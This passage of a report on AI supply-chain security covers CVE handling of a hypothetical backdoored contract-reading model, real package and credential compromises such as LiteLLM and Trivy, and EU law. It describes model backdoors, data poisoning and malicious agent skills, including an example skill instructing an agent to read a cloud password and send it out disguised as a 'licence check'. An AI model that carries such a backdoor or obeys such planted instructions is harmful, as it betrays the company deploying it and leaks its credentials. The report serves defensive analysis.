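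The flaw first needs a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which numbers each publicly disclosed flaw so that everyone can tell they are discussing the same one. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), many of them software suppliers, assign the numbers and publish a record for each flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require each record to name at least one product and the type of flaw, and recommend naming the fixed versions. The weightbox record might list versions 2.0 to 2.5 as affected and 2.6 as fixed.

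Analysts then score the flaw's severity, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, what access or help the attacker needs, and how badly the attack harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. In CVSS version 3.1, a complete takeover of the program scores 8.8 if the attacker works over a network and needs no account but relies on somebody to load the file.

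The engineer then searches her SBOMs and finds weightbox 2.4 in the contract assistant, but that doesn't prove the bug can do any harm there. Software suppliers can tell customers whether a product is affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation by issuing a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement. NTIA, the US agency that hosted the work on VEX, notes in *Vulnerability-Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2021) that VEX doesn't have to be part of an SBOM. OpenSSF, which collected accounts of VEX from companies such as Google and Red Hat, explains that most entries on a security team's daily list are harmless, but finding the harmful ones takes a lot of investigation.

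The assistant does load the dangerous kind of file, so the engineer installs version 2.6. The maintainers can point to the lines they changed and show that the crafted file no longer works.

### Can a backdoor get a CVE number?

Suppose the base model has a backdoor that makes it ignore the termination clause in any contract containing a certain three-word phrase. A supplier that knows the phrase puts it in its contracts, and the assistant tells staff that they can't drop that supplier at thirty days' notice.

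The CVE Program forbids CNAs from deciding whether to assign a number based solely on the type of technology, and it lists AI as an example. A CNA therefore can't refuse just because the flaw is in a model. CNAs have more discretion over backdoors, because they "may" treat a product as vulnerable if somebody has modified it to make it malicious. The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, gets the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a body higher up in the programme decides whether it counts as a vulnerability. A CNA that can't reach a clear decision should assign a number.

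CVE's rules would apply differently to other parts of the assistant. They advise against assigning numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available, so a backdoor in the company's own adapter would probably not get one. A flaw in the hosted model could get one, because CVE has a tag for flaws that exist only in hosted services. If a product has no version, the record can identify it by date.

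AI flaws have had CVE numbers for years. Notes from the CVE Program (2023) mention CVE-2019-20634, which concerns cloning a machine learning model. They also suggest that some CNAs, the organisations that assign CVE numbers, may not have realised they could assign them to such flaws. The CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft playbook from the programme's AI working group on when to assign numbers for loading bugs and prompt injection. The group stressed that most problems arise in the applications that use models.

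CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, published a record of one such problem, which could let an attacker use prompt injection to extract private content from GitLab, a platform for storing and building code. The record follows the usual format, listing three ranges of affected versions and the release that ends each range. But GitLab could fix its application without changing a model's weights.

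*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. About 2,000 records (1.57%) were relevant to AI, and most of those described traditional flaws. Model flaws may be rare, or people may not be reporting them as CVEs.

### Which models does the backdoor affect?

The weightbox record can give a range of versions because developers added the faulty lines in one release and removed them in another. Model version numbers are less informative because they don't show whether the maker trained version 3.2 of the base model from scratch or continued from the backdoored 3.1. To tell whether a version has the backdoor, someone has to test it or know how the maker trained it. A quantized copy may have the same backdoor but a different name and digest.

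Assigning CVE numbers to derived models is harder still. When several products share vulnerable code, the CVE Program requires a single CVE number for all of them. The company's adapter fits this rule well because it runs with the unchanged base weights. Fully fine-tuned, merged and distilled models fit it less well because they may share few or none of the parent's exact weights. The rules don't define what counts as shared code in model weights. A CNA that isn't sure whether products share vulnerable code should give them separate numbers, so one backdoor could receive dozens of CVE numbers.

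A CVE record can mark a product's status as "unknown", and may leave it that way if nobody has investigated. The record for a flaw in a base model could list the models known to derive from it as "unknown" until someone tests them. Producing that list would require lineage records, which many model makers leave blank.

### How severe is it, and who can exploit it?

The backdoor's severity depends on what people do with the model's answers. The table gives CVSS 3.1 scores for three uses, assuming that the attacker sends the contract over a network and that somebody at the company has to ask the model about it.

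| Use of the base model | Harm | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Staff check every answer against the contract | Limited harm to integrity | 4.3 |
| Staff act on the answers unchecked | Serious harm to integrity | 6.5 |
| An AI agent acts on the answers and can run any command on the server | Serious harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability | 8.8 |

Someone who scores a flaw in a model doesn't know how every application uses that model, but the same is true of a bug in a software library. CVSS handles this by letting each organisation adjust the published score for its own systems. It is less well suited to a backdoor that works only some of the time, because the nearest measure, attack complexity, can only be low or high.

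A VEX statement is also harder to write for a model. A software supplier can often say a product isn't affected because the product omits the faulty code or never runs it. A model rarely has an unused section, so its supplier would usually have to argue that an attacker can't get the trigger phrase to the model, or that something blocks it. That might be true of a tool that reads only text written by the company's own staff, but the contract assistant reads documents written by outsiders.

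### Is retraining a patch?

The closest thing to a patch is to remove the poisoned documents and retrain the model from scratch. This is expensive, works only if the maker can find the documents, and changes many answers that were fine before. Further training on clean data is cheaper, but it weakened Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor only slowly.

Suppose further training cuts the backdoor's success rate from 98% to 2%. If the dishonest supplier tries it once on each of 50 contracts with the company, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A CVE record can list the retrained model as affected, unaffected or unknown, but has no standard field for a 2% success rate. The programme's rule on incomplete fixes comes closest to covering this case. It allows a CNA to give the remaining weakness a new number or keep the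 old one, but doesn't specify how small that weakness must be before the flaw counts as fixed.

Software patches can be incomplete, but developers can usually explain why a patch should work. When a model is retrained to fix a flaw, the main evidence that the fix worked is that the trigger failed in tests, and a different wording of the trigger might still succeed.

The fix also doesn't reach derived models automatically. The company has to fine-tune a new adapter for the retrained base model and test the whole assistant again. Developers of merged and fully fine-tuned models have to remake theirs. Developers who copy a library's code into their programs similarly have to rebuild them after a fix, though this usually takes far fewer resources than remaking a model.

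In the meantime, the company could work around the flaw by blocking contracts that contain the phrase, but someone would have to publish the phrase or share it privately. Publishing it would help defenders test their models but also show attackers what to write.

### Flagged models in open-source projects

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, October 2026) reported how far known problems in models had spread. The study started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged in scans by January 2026. The flags cover three kinds of threat: code that runs when someone loads the file, hidden changes to the model's architecture, and unsafe operations that run while the model is in use. The scans don't cover data poisoning, so the study doesn't measure backdoors like the one in the example.

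Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub for the exact names of these models. They then used Hugging Face's records to find derived models and Spaces, the applications that people run on the site.

| Where the flagged models appear | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
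| Fine-tuned descendants | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

A mention in code doesn't prove that the program loads the model. The most-mentioned model, with 976 mentions, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing. But the search also missed any program that assembles a model's name as it runs. The counts measure possible exposure rather than successful attacks.

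One sentiment classifier has more than 655,000 downloads and appears in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces. Developers have fine-tuned 24 models from it. Only four of those have moved to the safer SafeTensors format, and most of the 24 had not been scanned. Across the study, 43 of the 419 descendants had flags of their own. A loading flaw can pass from parent to child through the file format. Converting the child to a safe format removes that flaw, but a learned backdoor would survive the conversion because it is in the weights.

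Existing metadata misses many of these paths because each record covers only one part. The scanner's warning stays with the model on the hub, the developer's code is on GitHub, and the finished application may be in a container image. A "base model" tag can link a derived model to its parent, but not to the programs that use either. Package managers have tools that check a project's declared dependencies against published advisories. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models, whose names often pass through several variables and functions before a program loads them.

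The researchers also examined how developers load the models, using 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories. None of the recurring loading patterns checked the model's hash or provenance. For five common frameworks, they identified 554 relevant loading paths and judged that 553 met the conditions for the reported flaw. In 261 of these, the developer had left out or switched off a safeguard. Some of the omissions may be harmless, because PyTorch, a common machine learning library, has used its safer loading mode by default since version 2.6. A good exploitability statement would have to record details such as the library version.

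### Proposals for AI flaws

Nguyen and colleagues propose machine-readable vulnerability records to accompany AIBOMs, much as VEX accompanies SBOMs. Unlike ordinary VEX, these records would also track a flaw through fine-tuned models and the programs that use them. The proposal extends the system built for software and addresses the problem of derived models more directly than the other proposals do.

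AIVEX is an extension too. SecurityWeek's *Meet AIVEX, a New Triage Model Built to Reduce Supply Chain Threat* describes two linked proposals by the security architect Devashri Datta. The first adds a layer of context above CVSS and VEX, covering whether the component performs a safety-critical function, which stage of the AI lifecycle the flaw affects, how bad the real consequences would be, and how the surroundings change the chance of exploitation. The second, AIVEX, adds machine-readable fields to CycloneDX's version of VEX for such information and the model's provenance. Datta says the CycloneDX working group is considering it.

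Her example compares a flaw scored 9.8 in a back-office dashboard with one scored 5.2 in the sensors of a delivery robot. A company that sorts by score would fix the dashboard first, although the robot could injure someone. This is a good argument for adding context, but the robot's flaw is an ordinary input-validation bug, and the same reasoning would apply to a lift or an insulin pump with no AI in it. None of the proposed fields SecurityWeek describes gives a backdoor's success rate. Security staff would also have to supply the context by hand. Datta (2026) notes in *Moving Beyond Severity Scores* that many organisations already struggle to turn SBOMs and VEX documents into clear decisions.

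Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for existing programmes for reporting and classifying security flaws to expand to cover attacks such as poisoning. The Common Weakness Enumeration, the standard list of types of software flaw, already includes prompt injection. It added the entry in version 4.16 after a submission in June 2024, according to the entry's history on CIRCL.

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) goes furthest towards a separate system. It argues that the existing lists were designed for static flaws in code, and proposes an AI Vulnerability Database with its own formats for disclosing, analysing and cataloguing flaws, supported by AIBOMs. The database could replace CVE for AI flaws or run alongside it. For the contract assistant, the engineer would have to search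 two databases, and a loading bug like the one in weightbox could plausibly appear in both.

### Defects or tendencies?

The evidence supports two readings. The first is that the shared system needs only a few new fields, such as the digests of affected weights, the status of each known derived model, and an attack's success rate under a stated test. The second is that most flaws in models are statistical tendencies, which can't be recorded as a list of separate defects.

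NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the best case for the second reading. Almost any model will sometimes reveal training data or can be manipulated by a cleverly worded prompt. Assigning each model a CVE number would only restate that models are open to known types of attack, and users would have no fix to install. NVIDIA compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. The database runs the commands as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed them on.

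Zafran's *No CVE No Problem* adds that traditional classification assumes a vulnerability has a clear cause, steps to reproduce it, affected versions and a vendor responsible for the fix. When an AI system misbehaves, the cause might be the weights, the retrieved documents, the tools or the settings, and the same prompt can give different results.

But NVIDIA, the strongest opponent of CVE numbers for models, accepts that a deliberately backdoored model might deserve one, because poisoned weights are a specific artifact that people can track. It suggests asking whether the model has failed in a way that breaks a security property, and whether a CVE number would help users find and fix that particular model. For the backdoored base model, the answer to both is yes, though NVIDIA would still often prefer to handle such cases through provenance checks.

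The two readings therefore mostly describe different flaws. The CVE system can record a planted backdoor with a known trigger because it is close enough to a software defect. A general weakness to clever prompts doesn't qualify, but CVE already leaves out comparable weaknesses in ordinary software. Its rules advise against assigning numbers to brute-force attacks that simply overwhelm a service, or to ways around detection tools known to be imperfect. Companies manage those risks with limits, testing and monitoring, and they can manage a model's general weaknesses the same way, without a second database.

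More fields won't help much if nobody fills them in or can match them to products. Participants at a CVE Program (2026) forum in July complained that inconsistent names and missing identifiers already make it hard to match flaws to ordinary software products. They reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the programme. The workload is also growing quickly, from 48,171 CVEs in 2025 to a forecast 70,135 in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*.

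The hardest cases fall between a defect and a tendency. A backdoor may work almost every time in the base model, half the time in a fine-tuned descendant and once in a thousand attempts after more training. In the base model it is a defect that a CVE record can describe, but with further training it gradually becomes a tendency. There is no rule yet for deciding when a descendant no longer counts as affected.

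## What real attacks on AI supply chains have exploited

In the best-documented attacks on AI supply chains up to late 2026, attackers targeted packages, build systems and credentials, and more recently add-ons for AI agents. None of these attacks tampered with what a model had learned. The table lists eight cases, counting two rounds of one attack separately. Ultralytics is a Python package for recognising objects in images, and LiteLLM is a library that programs use to call many different AI models. Trivy is a security scanner, and ClawHub is a marketplace for agent add-ons called skills.

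| Case | Entry point | What the attacker altered | Damage | Control that would have stopped or exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch test builds, December 2022 | The installer's choice between two registries | A dependency, by uploading a package with the same name | Theft of files and SSH keys, which give access to other machines | Fix the digest of every dependency |
| Hugging Face models, February 2024 | Open uploads to a model hub | About 100 model files, which ran code when loaded | Attackers could run any code on the user's machine | File formats that cannot carry code (AI-specific) |
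| Ultralytics, first round, December 2024 | The build workflow | A cache that the build used | Hidden cryptocurrency mining | Isolated builds, as in SLSA Build L3 |
| Ultralytics, second round, December 2024 | An old PyPI token | The published package | Hidden cryptocurrency mining | Revoke old tokens; refuse packages without provenance |
| Trivy, March 2026 | A stolen access token | 76 of 77 version tags | Exposure of its users' credentials | Pin the exact code, not the version tag |
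| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Credentials that the compromised Trivy could read | Two published releases | About 47,000 downloads of credential-stealing malware | Pin the scanner; keep publishing credentials away from it |
| ClawHub, early 2026 | Open uploads to a marketplace | Skills with malicious instructions | Theft of passwords and cryptocurrency keys | Vet uploads; limit what the agent may do (AI-specific) |
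| LiteLLM, October 2026 | A leaked key that nobody had revoked | The repository that the release was built from | About 49,000 downloads of credential-stealing malware | Revoke the key; check the source repository |

The last column is a judgement based on how each attack worked. These are prominent cases, not a random sample, so the proportions are weak evidence about AI supply chain attacks in general. Still, ordinary software controls would have been enough against six of the eight attacks.

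### A borrowed name and a poisoned cache

PyTorch's developers kept a dependency called torchtriton in their own package index. In December 2022, somebody uploaded a different package to PyPI under the same name, and Python's installer installed that one instead. According to PyTorch, the PyPI package collected SSH keys, environment variables and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, then sent them out hidden in DNS lookups. The code that did this ran only if a program imported the package, which PyTorch doesn't do by default. Wiz (2022) reports that the package's creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data.

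An SBOM that listed only the name torchtriton would have been the same whether the real package or the fake one was installed. An installer that checked the package against the expected digest would have rejected the fake.

The Ultralytics attack is a good test of what provenance can do because the attacker published malicious releases in two ways. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attacker first poisoned a cache, a store of files that the project's build workflow reused to save time. The official workflow then built and published the malware, so the attestations on these releases were accurate. They still helped investigators by showing that the malicious code had entered through the source repository or the build, not through a stolen upload token.

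In the second round, the attacker did use a token, probably one left over from the project's earlier way of publishing. These releases had no attestations and matched no activity in the source repository. An installer that required provenance would have rejected them but accepted the first round's releases. Stopping the first round would have taken the isolated builds of SLSA's Build L3.

Both rounds of the Ultralytics attack installed cryptocurrency-mining software on victims' machines. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the malicious packages were online for a total of more than 12 hours.

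### LiteLLM, twice in a year

The first LiteLLM compromise began with Trivy, a security tool. According to Akamai, a network security company, a group called TeamPCP stole an access token through a badly configured Trivy workflow. In March 2026, the group used the token to attach malicious code to 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's plug-in for GitHub's build service. Anyone who requested a familiar version could then get malware. The attack exploited the assumption that a version always means the same file, which is false when someone can move its tag.

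LiteLLM's build ran Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had compromised. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the company's account of the incident, lists three causes: all the build steps shared one environment, long-lived publishing credentials were available in it, and nobody had pinned the version of Trivy. The scanner could therefore read the credentials, and on 24 March the attackers used them to publish two malicious releases of LiteLLM. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes malicious releases of telnyx, a communications package, to the same exposure.

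PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM releases after about 40 minutes. Willison (2026) cites an analysis that found 46,996 downloads in that time and 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which had no version rule that would have blocked the malware. The download count doesn't show how many users were affected, because one automated build system can download a package many times. The security company CloudSEK estimated that 2,500 organisations were exposed, but SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) notes that this figure is a reconstruction that needs independent checking. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), users of the official container image were not affected because the image pins its dependencies.

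Cesarano and Monperrus use this incident as an example of a hijacked build system that issues valid signatures for malicious output. LiteLLM's early findings suggest that the attacker instead bypassed the official pipeline and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, as in the second round of the Ultralytics attack. Provenance could have exposed this only if LiteLLM had already been publishing it, because users could then have noticed that it was missing.

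Cesarano and Monperrus's description fits the October attack much better. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that somebody at the company had put in a public repository in May. The company noticed and removed the file but didn't revoke the key, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The key gave the attacker access to an internal tool for running AI agents, where they found a token with control over all of LiteLLM's repositories.

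The attacker stole three GitHub tokens. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the attacker used stolen tokens to push the malicious packages and approve them. Neely (2026), summarising the maintainers' account in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, writes that the attacker then pointed the official release pipeline at a lookalike repository, and the pipeline built, signed and published the result.

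This is almost exactly the attack the engineer has to watch for with clausecut, in which someone builds a doctored copy of the code on a reputable platform. If the provenance listed the lookalike repository, she would have caught it by checking the source. A rule requiring two people to approve every change would probably have failed, because an attacker with several developers' tokens can supply both approvals.

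LiteLLM had rebuilt its pipeline after March, with isolated environments and stronger release checks. Those changes addressed the causes of the first attack, but an intruder with the developers' credentials could still use the new pipeline. The malicious release stayed on PyPI for about two hours. According to Martin, within about four and a half hours of uploading it, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials would unlock. The attacker sought access to AI models but broke in using a leaked key.

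### Model files and agent skills

In February 2024, researchers found roughly one hundred malicious models on Hugging Face. Cesarano and Monperrus describe the payloads as code that ran on any machine that loaded the models. Although the models were AI components, the attackers used the files as containers for ordinary malware, and the weights inside could have been harmless. A file format that can't carry code removes this threat without anyone having to understand the model.

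Skills are harder to classify. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent used as a personal assistant, can gain new abilities by installing skills from ClawHub, which let almost anyone upload them. SC Media reports that the security company Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills then on the site and found 341 malicious ones (12%), of which 335 seemed to come from a single campaign. *ClawHavoc*, a later report by the security company Antiy, counted at least 1,184. Many of the malicious skills posed as cryptocurrency trading tools. They stole exchange keys, wallet keys and browser passwords, among other things, according to The Hacker News (2026).

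A skill is mainly a text file that explains in plain language how to do a task, sometimes with scripts attached. Attackers hid malicious instructions in what looked like normal documentation, according to SC Media's *Massive OpenClaw supply chain attack floods OpenClaw with malicious skills*.

Suppose the company turns its contract assistant into an agent and installs a skill for drafting termination letters. The skill's file contains instructions to take the supplier's address from the contract and keep the letter under a page. It also includes an instruction to read the company's cloud password from a settings file and send it to an outside server as a "licence check". None of these instructions is program code, but an agent with access to files and the network may carry them out. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that such a skill needs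 no conventional exploit, because it can use the access the agent already has.

Software security depends heavily on telling code from data. Developers review, sign and scan code because it runs, and worry less about a README file because nothing executes it. But any text an AI agent reads may work as an instruction, including a contract from a dishonest supplier. An engineer can read a skill, like other symbolic artifacts, but its effect depends on how a trained model interprets it, so one model might follow a sentence added to the skill and another might refuse.

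SBOMs and malware scanners are less reliable when an attack is written as natural-language instructions instead of code. The SBOM guidance from CISA and its partners lets authors leave out files that are not code, so the inventory could easily miss a skill's instructions. Malware scanners look for known patterns, and an attacker can keep rewording an instruction to avoid them.

Other software security practices carry over well. The company can sign a skill, pin its digest and have a second person review every change. Reviewing a page of English is much less work than reviewing a package. The AI-specific measure is to limit what the agent can do after it has read the text, for example by requiring approval before it sends anything outside the company.

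Many of the skills in the ClawHub campaign relied on persuading the human user to run a malicious command, an old trick that works without an AI agent. The campaign is therefore weaker evidence of a new kind of attack than its size suggests.

### How much ordinary software is there to attack?

Attackers may favour ordinary software partly because AI systems contain so much of it. Cesarano and Monperrus counted about 392 million lines in a stack of 48 projects. They used a language model to propose candidates for the stack and kept a project only if a primary source, such as a company's engineering blog, confirmed that it was used in production.

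Shared infrastructure, such as software for running containers and monitoring systems, accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines of code in the chosen projects themselves. One compromised component there can reach data preparation, training and the finished service at once.

The count excludes models, datasets, and software that a system loads only when it runs, such as graphics drivers. It therefore shows that attackers have a great deal of ordinary code to target in an AI system, but not whether that code is a bigger risk than the models.

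The problems that developers report give a rough comparison. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) started from active models on Hugging Face in January 2025, found 8,972 links to GitHub projects, and collected about 2.2 million discussions from the two sites. Searching for words such as "vulnerability" picked out only about 1% of the discussions, so the researchers trained a classifier, which raised the total to 312,868 that seemed to concern security. They drew a random sample, discarded false alarms, and read and labelled the remaining 753 posts.

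| Subject | Problems | Share | Share without compatibility problems | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project's own software and systems | 945 | 62% | 52% | 369 |
| Outside packages, tools and services | 339 | 22% | 28% | 289 |
| Models | 164 | 11% | 14% | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 5% | 6% | 6 |

The figures count labels, not posts, because one post can contain several problems. The fourth column is needed because Nguyen and colleagues define security broadly enough to include accidents. The most common problem they found, with 325 labels, is software that crashes or becomes unstable because its parts don't work together. Few security teams would treat most of these as attacks. Excluding them, models and data together still make up only about a fifth of the problems.

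The category boundaries also increase the count of software problems. The 85 reports of unsafe file loading count as software problems, although the dangerous file is often a model. Conversely, developers sometimes solved a model problem with a software fix. For images crafted to deceive a model, they proposed ordinary input checking.

The solutions column suggests that developers know much less about how to handle problems in a model or dataset. With only six solutions for data, they may also have less reason to raise data problems. The study covers only open-source projects, and it measures what developers notice and discuss, which may differ from what attackers do.

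### Matching attacks to security tasks

A framework is more useful if its tasks would have hindered real attackers. *Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested this for three major software incidents: SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils. In the last of these, somebody spent more than two years gaining the trust of the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, then added a backdoor to it.

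They proceeded as follows:

1. They read 106 reports on the incidents and extracted each thing the attackers did, such as stealing a credential or disguising a file.
2. They matched these events to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The three incidents involved 114 of its 203 techniques, and 12 appeared in all three.
3. They looked for the tasks that would mitigate each technique, using the 73 tasks that Williams and colleagues had compiled from ten frameworks. Four methods proposed matches: following links between published frameworks, asking a language model, using the catalogue's own mitigations, and collecting recommendations from the reports.
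4. They accepted a match only if at least three of the methods agreed, which cut 4,366 candidates to 235.
5. They scored each task by multiplying the number of incidents it would help with by the number of techniques it mitigates.

Role-based access control, which gives people and programs only the permissions their roles require, scored highest, at 90. System monitoring scored 87, and boundary protection, such as firewalls, scored 75. Most of the ten highest-scoring tasks are general security measures rather than specific to supply chains. Depending on the incident, SLSA includes only 7% to 9% of the tasks that would have helped, and the SSDF includes 51% to 59%. SLSA's share is low because its subject is narrow, which doesn't mean that its few tasks are weak.

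Three useful tasks were missing from all ten frameworks: giving money, staff or other support to the open-source projects an organisation relies on, scanning its development and build environments for suspicious behaviour, and arranging in advance to share information and work with partners when an attack happens.

The Trivy attack complicates the advice about scanning because a scanner in the build environment is also a dependency. LiteLLM's scanner had access to the publishing credentials. A company that adds scanners needs to pin and isolate them like any other dependency.

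Hamer and colleagues measured whether a task should hinder a technique, not how well it does so in practice, and none of their three incidents was specific to AI. NIST's planned control overlays for AI similarly match attacks to controls, but they start from types of attack rather than from what intruders did in particular incidents. The table of eight cases is also much cruder than the work on SolarWinds. Still, the top-ranked task looks right for the two LiteLLM attacks, because both depended on credentials that were available where they shouldn't have been.

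### Would anyone notice poisoned data?

No case in the table involves poisoned training data or a backdoor in a model's weights. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because they are much harder to notice.

Malicious code usually has to do something visible, such as contacting a strange server or slowing the machine down by mining cryptocurrency. A Microsoft developer discovered the XZ Utils backdoor because it hurt performance. Poisoned weights run as fast as clean ones and don't contact any server. If they make the contract assistant misread one supplier's termination clause, the staff will probably assume the model made an ordinary mistake.

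Suppose attackers carried out 100 code attacks and 100 data attacks, and defenders caught 90% of the code attacks and 2% of the data attacks. The public record would contain 90 code attacks and two data attacks, although both kinds were equally common. These detection rates are invented, and the real rate for data attacks is unknown, so nobody can correct the record for the data attacks that defenders missed.

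Poisoning training data can also be inexpensive. Cesarano and Monperrus cite research that found it practical to poison a web-scale dataset for $60, and laboratory experiments have planted backdoors with a few hundred documents.

A better reason to think that data attacks are less common is that most known attackers wanted money quickly. Stolen credentials can pay off the same day, as the October attack on LiteLLM shows. Poisoning a dataset is a poor investment for an ordinary criminal, who has to wait for a developer to train on it and for a company to deploy the model, and may never learn whether either happened.

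We can infer little about spies or saboteurs from this argument. The intruders behind SolarWinds gained access in September 2019, and nobody discovered them until December 2020. The XZ Utils attacker was even more patient. Such attackers might well accept the slow and uncertain return from a poisoned dataset, and they would have good reason to prefer an attack that leaves so little evidence.

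## What law and certification require, and what assessing twice costs

Lawmakers are writing rules about poisoned training data, although the best-documented attacks on AI supply chains did not involve it. The EU has one law for the security of software products and another for AI, and a clause lets the same security work count under both. The US Congress has ordered an AI security framework for defence contractors and wants it to extend the certification scheme they already use. Both arrangements are close to a common set of requirements with additional ones for AI, though neither fully applies yet.

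### The EU's two laws

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security requirements for hardware and software products sold in the EU (European Union, 2024). Manufacturers must ship products without known exploitable flaws and protect programs and data from unauthorised changes. They must also document each product's components, including in a machine-readable SBOM that covers at least the top-level dependencies. CISA and its partners go further in their 2026 guidance and ask for dependencies at any depth. Under the CRA, the manufacturer would have to list clausecut in the SBOM but could leave out pagefont, which only clausecut needs.

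The CRA's list of requirements doesn't mention models or datasets. A base model that ships with the product is easy to regard as a component. Training data is harder to classify, because the duty concerns components "contained in" a product, and the contract questions used for training don't ship with the adapter.

The AI Act directly regulates the data behind high-risk systems. Its current wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Providers, who are usually the developers, must have practices that cover where their data came from, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, and what gaps or biases it has. They must write technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it available to the authorities for ten years. Customers get instructions for use, which have to describe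 the training data only "when appropriate". The voluntary G7 inventory covers similar facts about data, but in a list that could be supplied with the product.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks that extract confidential information.

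### When one declaration counts under both laws

The link between the laws is in the European Union's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024), which is part of the CRA. A high-risk AI product within the CRA's scope counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if:

- the product fulfils the CRA's security requirements;
- the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities comply with the CRA;
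- the manufacturer's declaration of conformity under the CRA demonstrates the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires.

The condition about the declaration matters most, because a manufacturer that had scanned its packages but ignored its training data would not meet it. An explanatory recital adds that the CRA risk assessment for such a product should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Under the clause, the manufacturer therefore avoids proving the same thing twice but still has to do the AI-specific work.

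Article 12 also combines the procedures, so the AI Act's conformity assessment normally covers both sets of cybersecurity requirements. If that assessment needs a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a national authority, the same body can check the CRA requirements too, provided the authority has examined its competence to do so. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reads this as a way to avoid duplicate checks by companies and regulators.

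Products that the CRA lists as important or critical, such as password managers, network management systems and smart meter gateways, can be an exception. The AI Act would let the makers of some of these products do their own assessments, while the CRA has stricter procedures. In that case, the CRA's procedure applies to cybersecurity and the AI Act's to everything else. The EU accepts two procedures here because a single one would have weakened the checks on products that other systems rely on for their security.

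### The contract assistant as a high-risk product

Searching supplier contracts is unlikely to count as high-risk under the AI Act. But if the company sold a version that customers install on their own servers, and it read employment contracts and appraisals to recommend whose employment to end, that use would be on the Act's high-risk list. The Act's exemption for minor tasks would not apply, because it does not cover systems that profile individuals.

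| Subject | Under the CRA | Under the AI Act | Can the CRA declaration cover both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 packages | List at least the top-level ones, and fix flaws without delay | Resist attacks that exploit vulnerabilities | Yes |
| Base model | Probably list it as a component | Take measures against poisoned pre-trained components | Yes, if it demonstrates those measures |
| Poisoning of the bought training questions | Consider it in the risk assessment | Take measures to prevent, detect and respond to it | Yes, on the same condition |
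| Records of the questions' origin and preparation | No specific duty | Keep them, and examine the data for gaps and biases | No |
| Quality of the answers | No specific duty | Declare accuracy, and withstand errors and faults | No |
| Human oversight | No specific duty | Enable people to understand and override the system | No |

The outdated index would probably fall in the answer-quality row, since no attacker caused the fault. A CRA declaration would not cover it, even though an ordinary dependency link in an SBOM could have helped prevent it. The distinction between cybersecurity and accuracy therefore doesn't match the one between software and AI.

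No outsider would have to check any of this before the product went on sale. For most of the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, including employment, the provider assesses itself without a notified body, so the company would decide whether its own measures against poisoning were good enough. Joining the two laws would save its staff some paperwork but no assessor's fees, since it would not need an outside assessor.

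Repairs could be more awkward. If someone found a backdoor in the base model, the CRA would require the company to deal with it without delay and, where technically feasible, to supply the security update separately from functionality changes. Retraining changes security and functionality together, so separating them may not be feasible. The AI Act would also require a new conformity assessment if the retraining counts as a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. The company could reduce the delay from reassessment by describing in its original assessment how it would retrain the model and test the result.

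Responsibility can also move along the supply chain. If the company sold only the original assistant and a customer adapted it to decide on dismissals, the customer would become the provider. The company would then have to give the customer technical documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. But it could avoid this duty by clearly specifying in advance, for example in its sales terms, that nobody should turn the assistant into a high-risk system. The customer could then be left without the records it needs.

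### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

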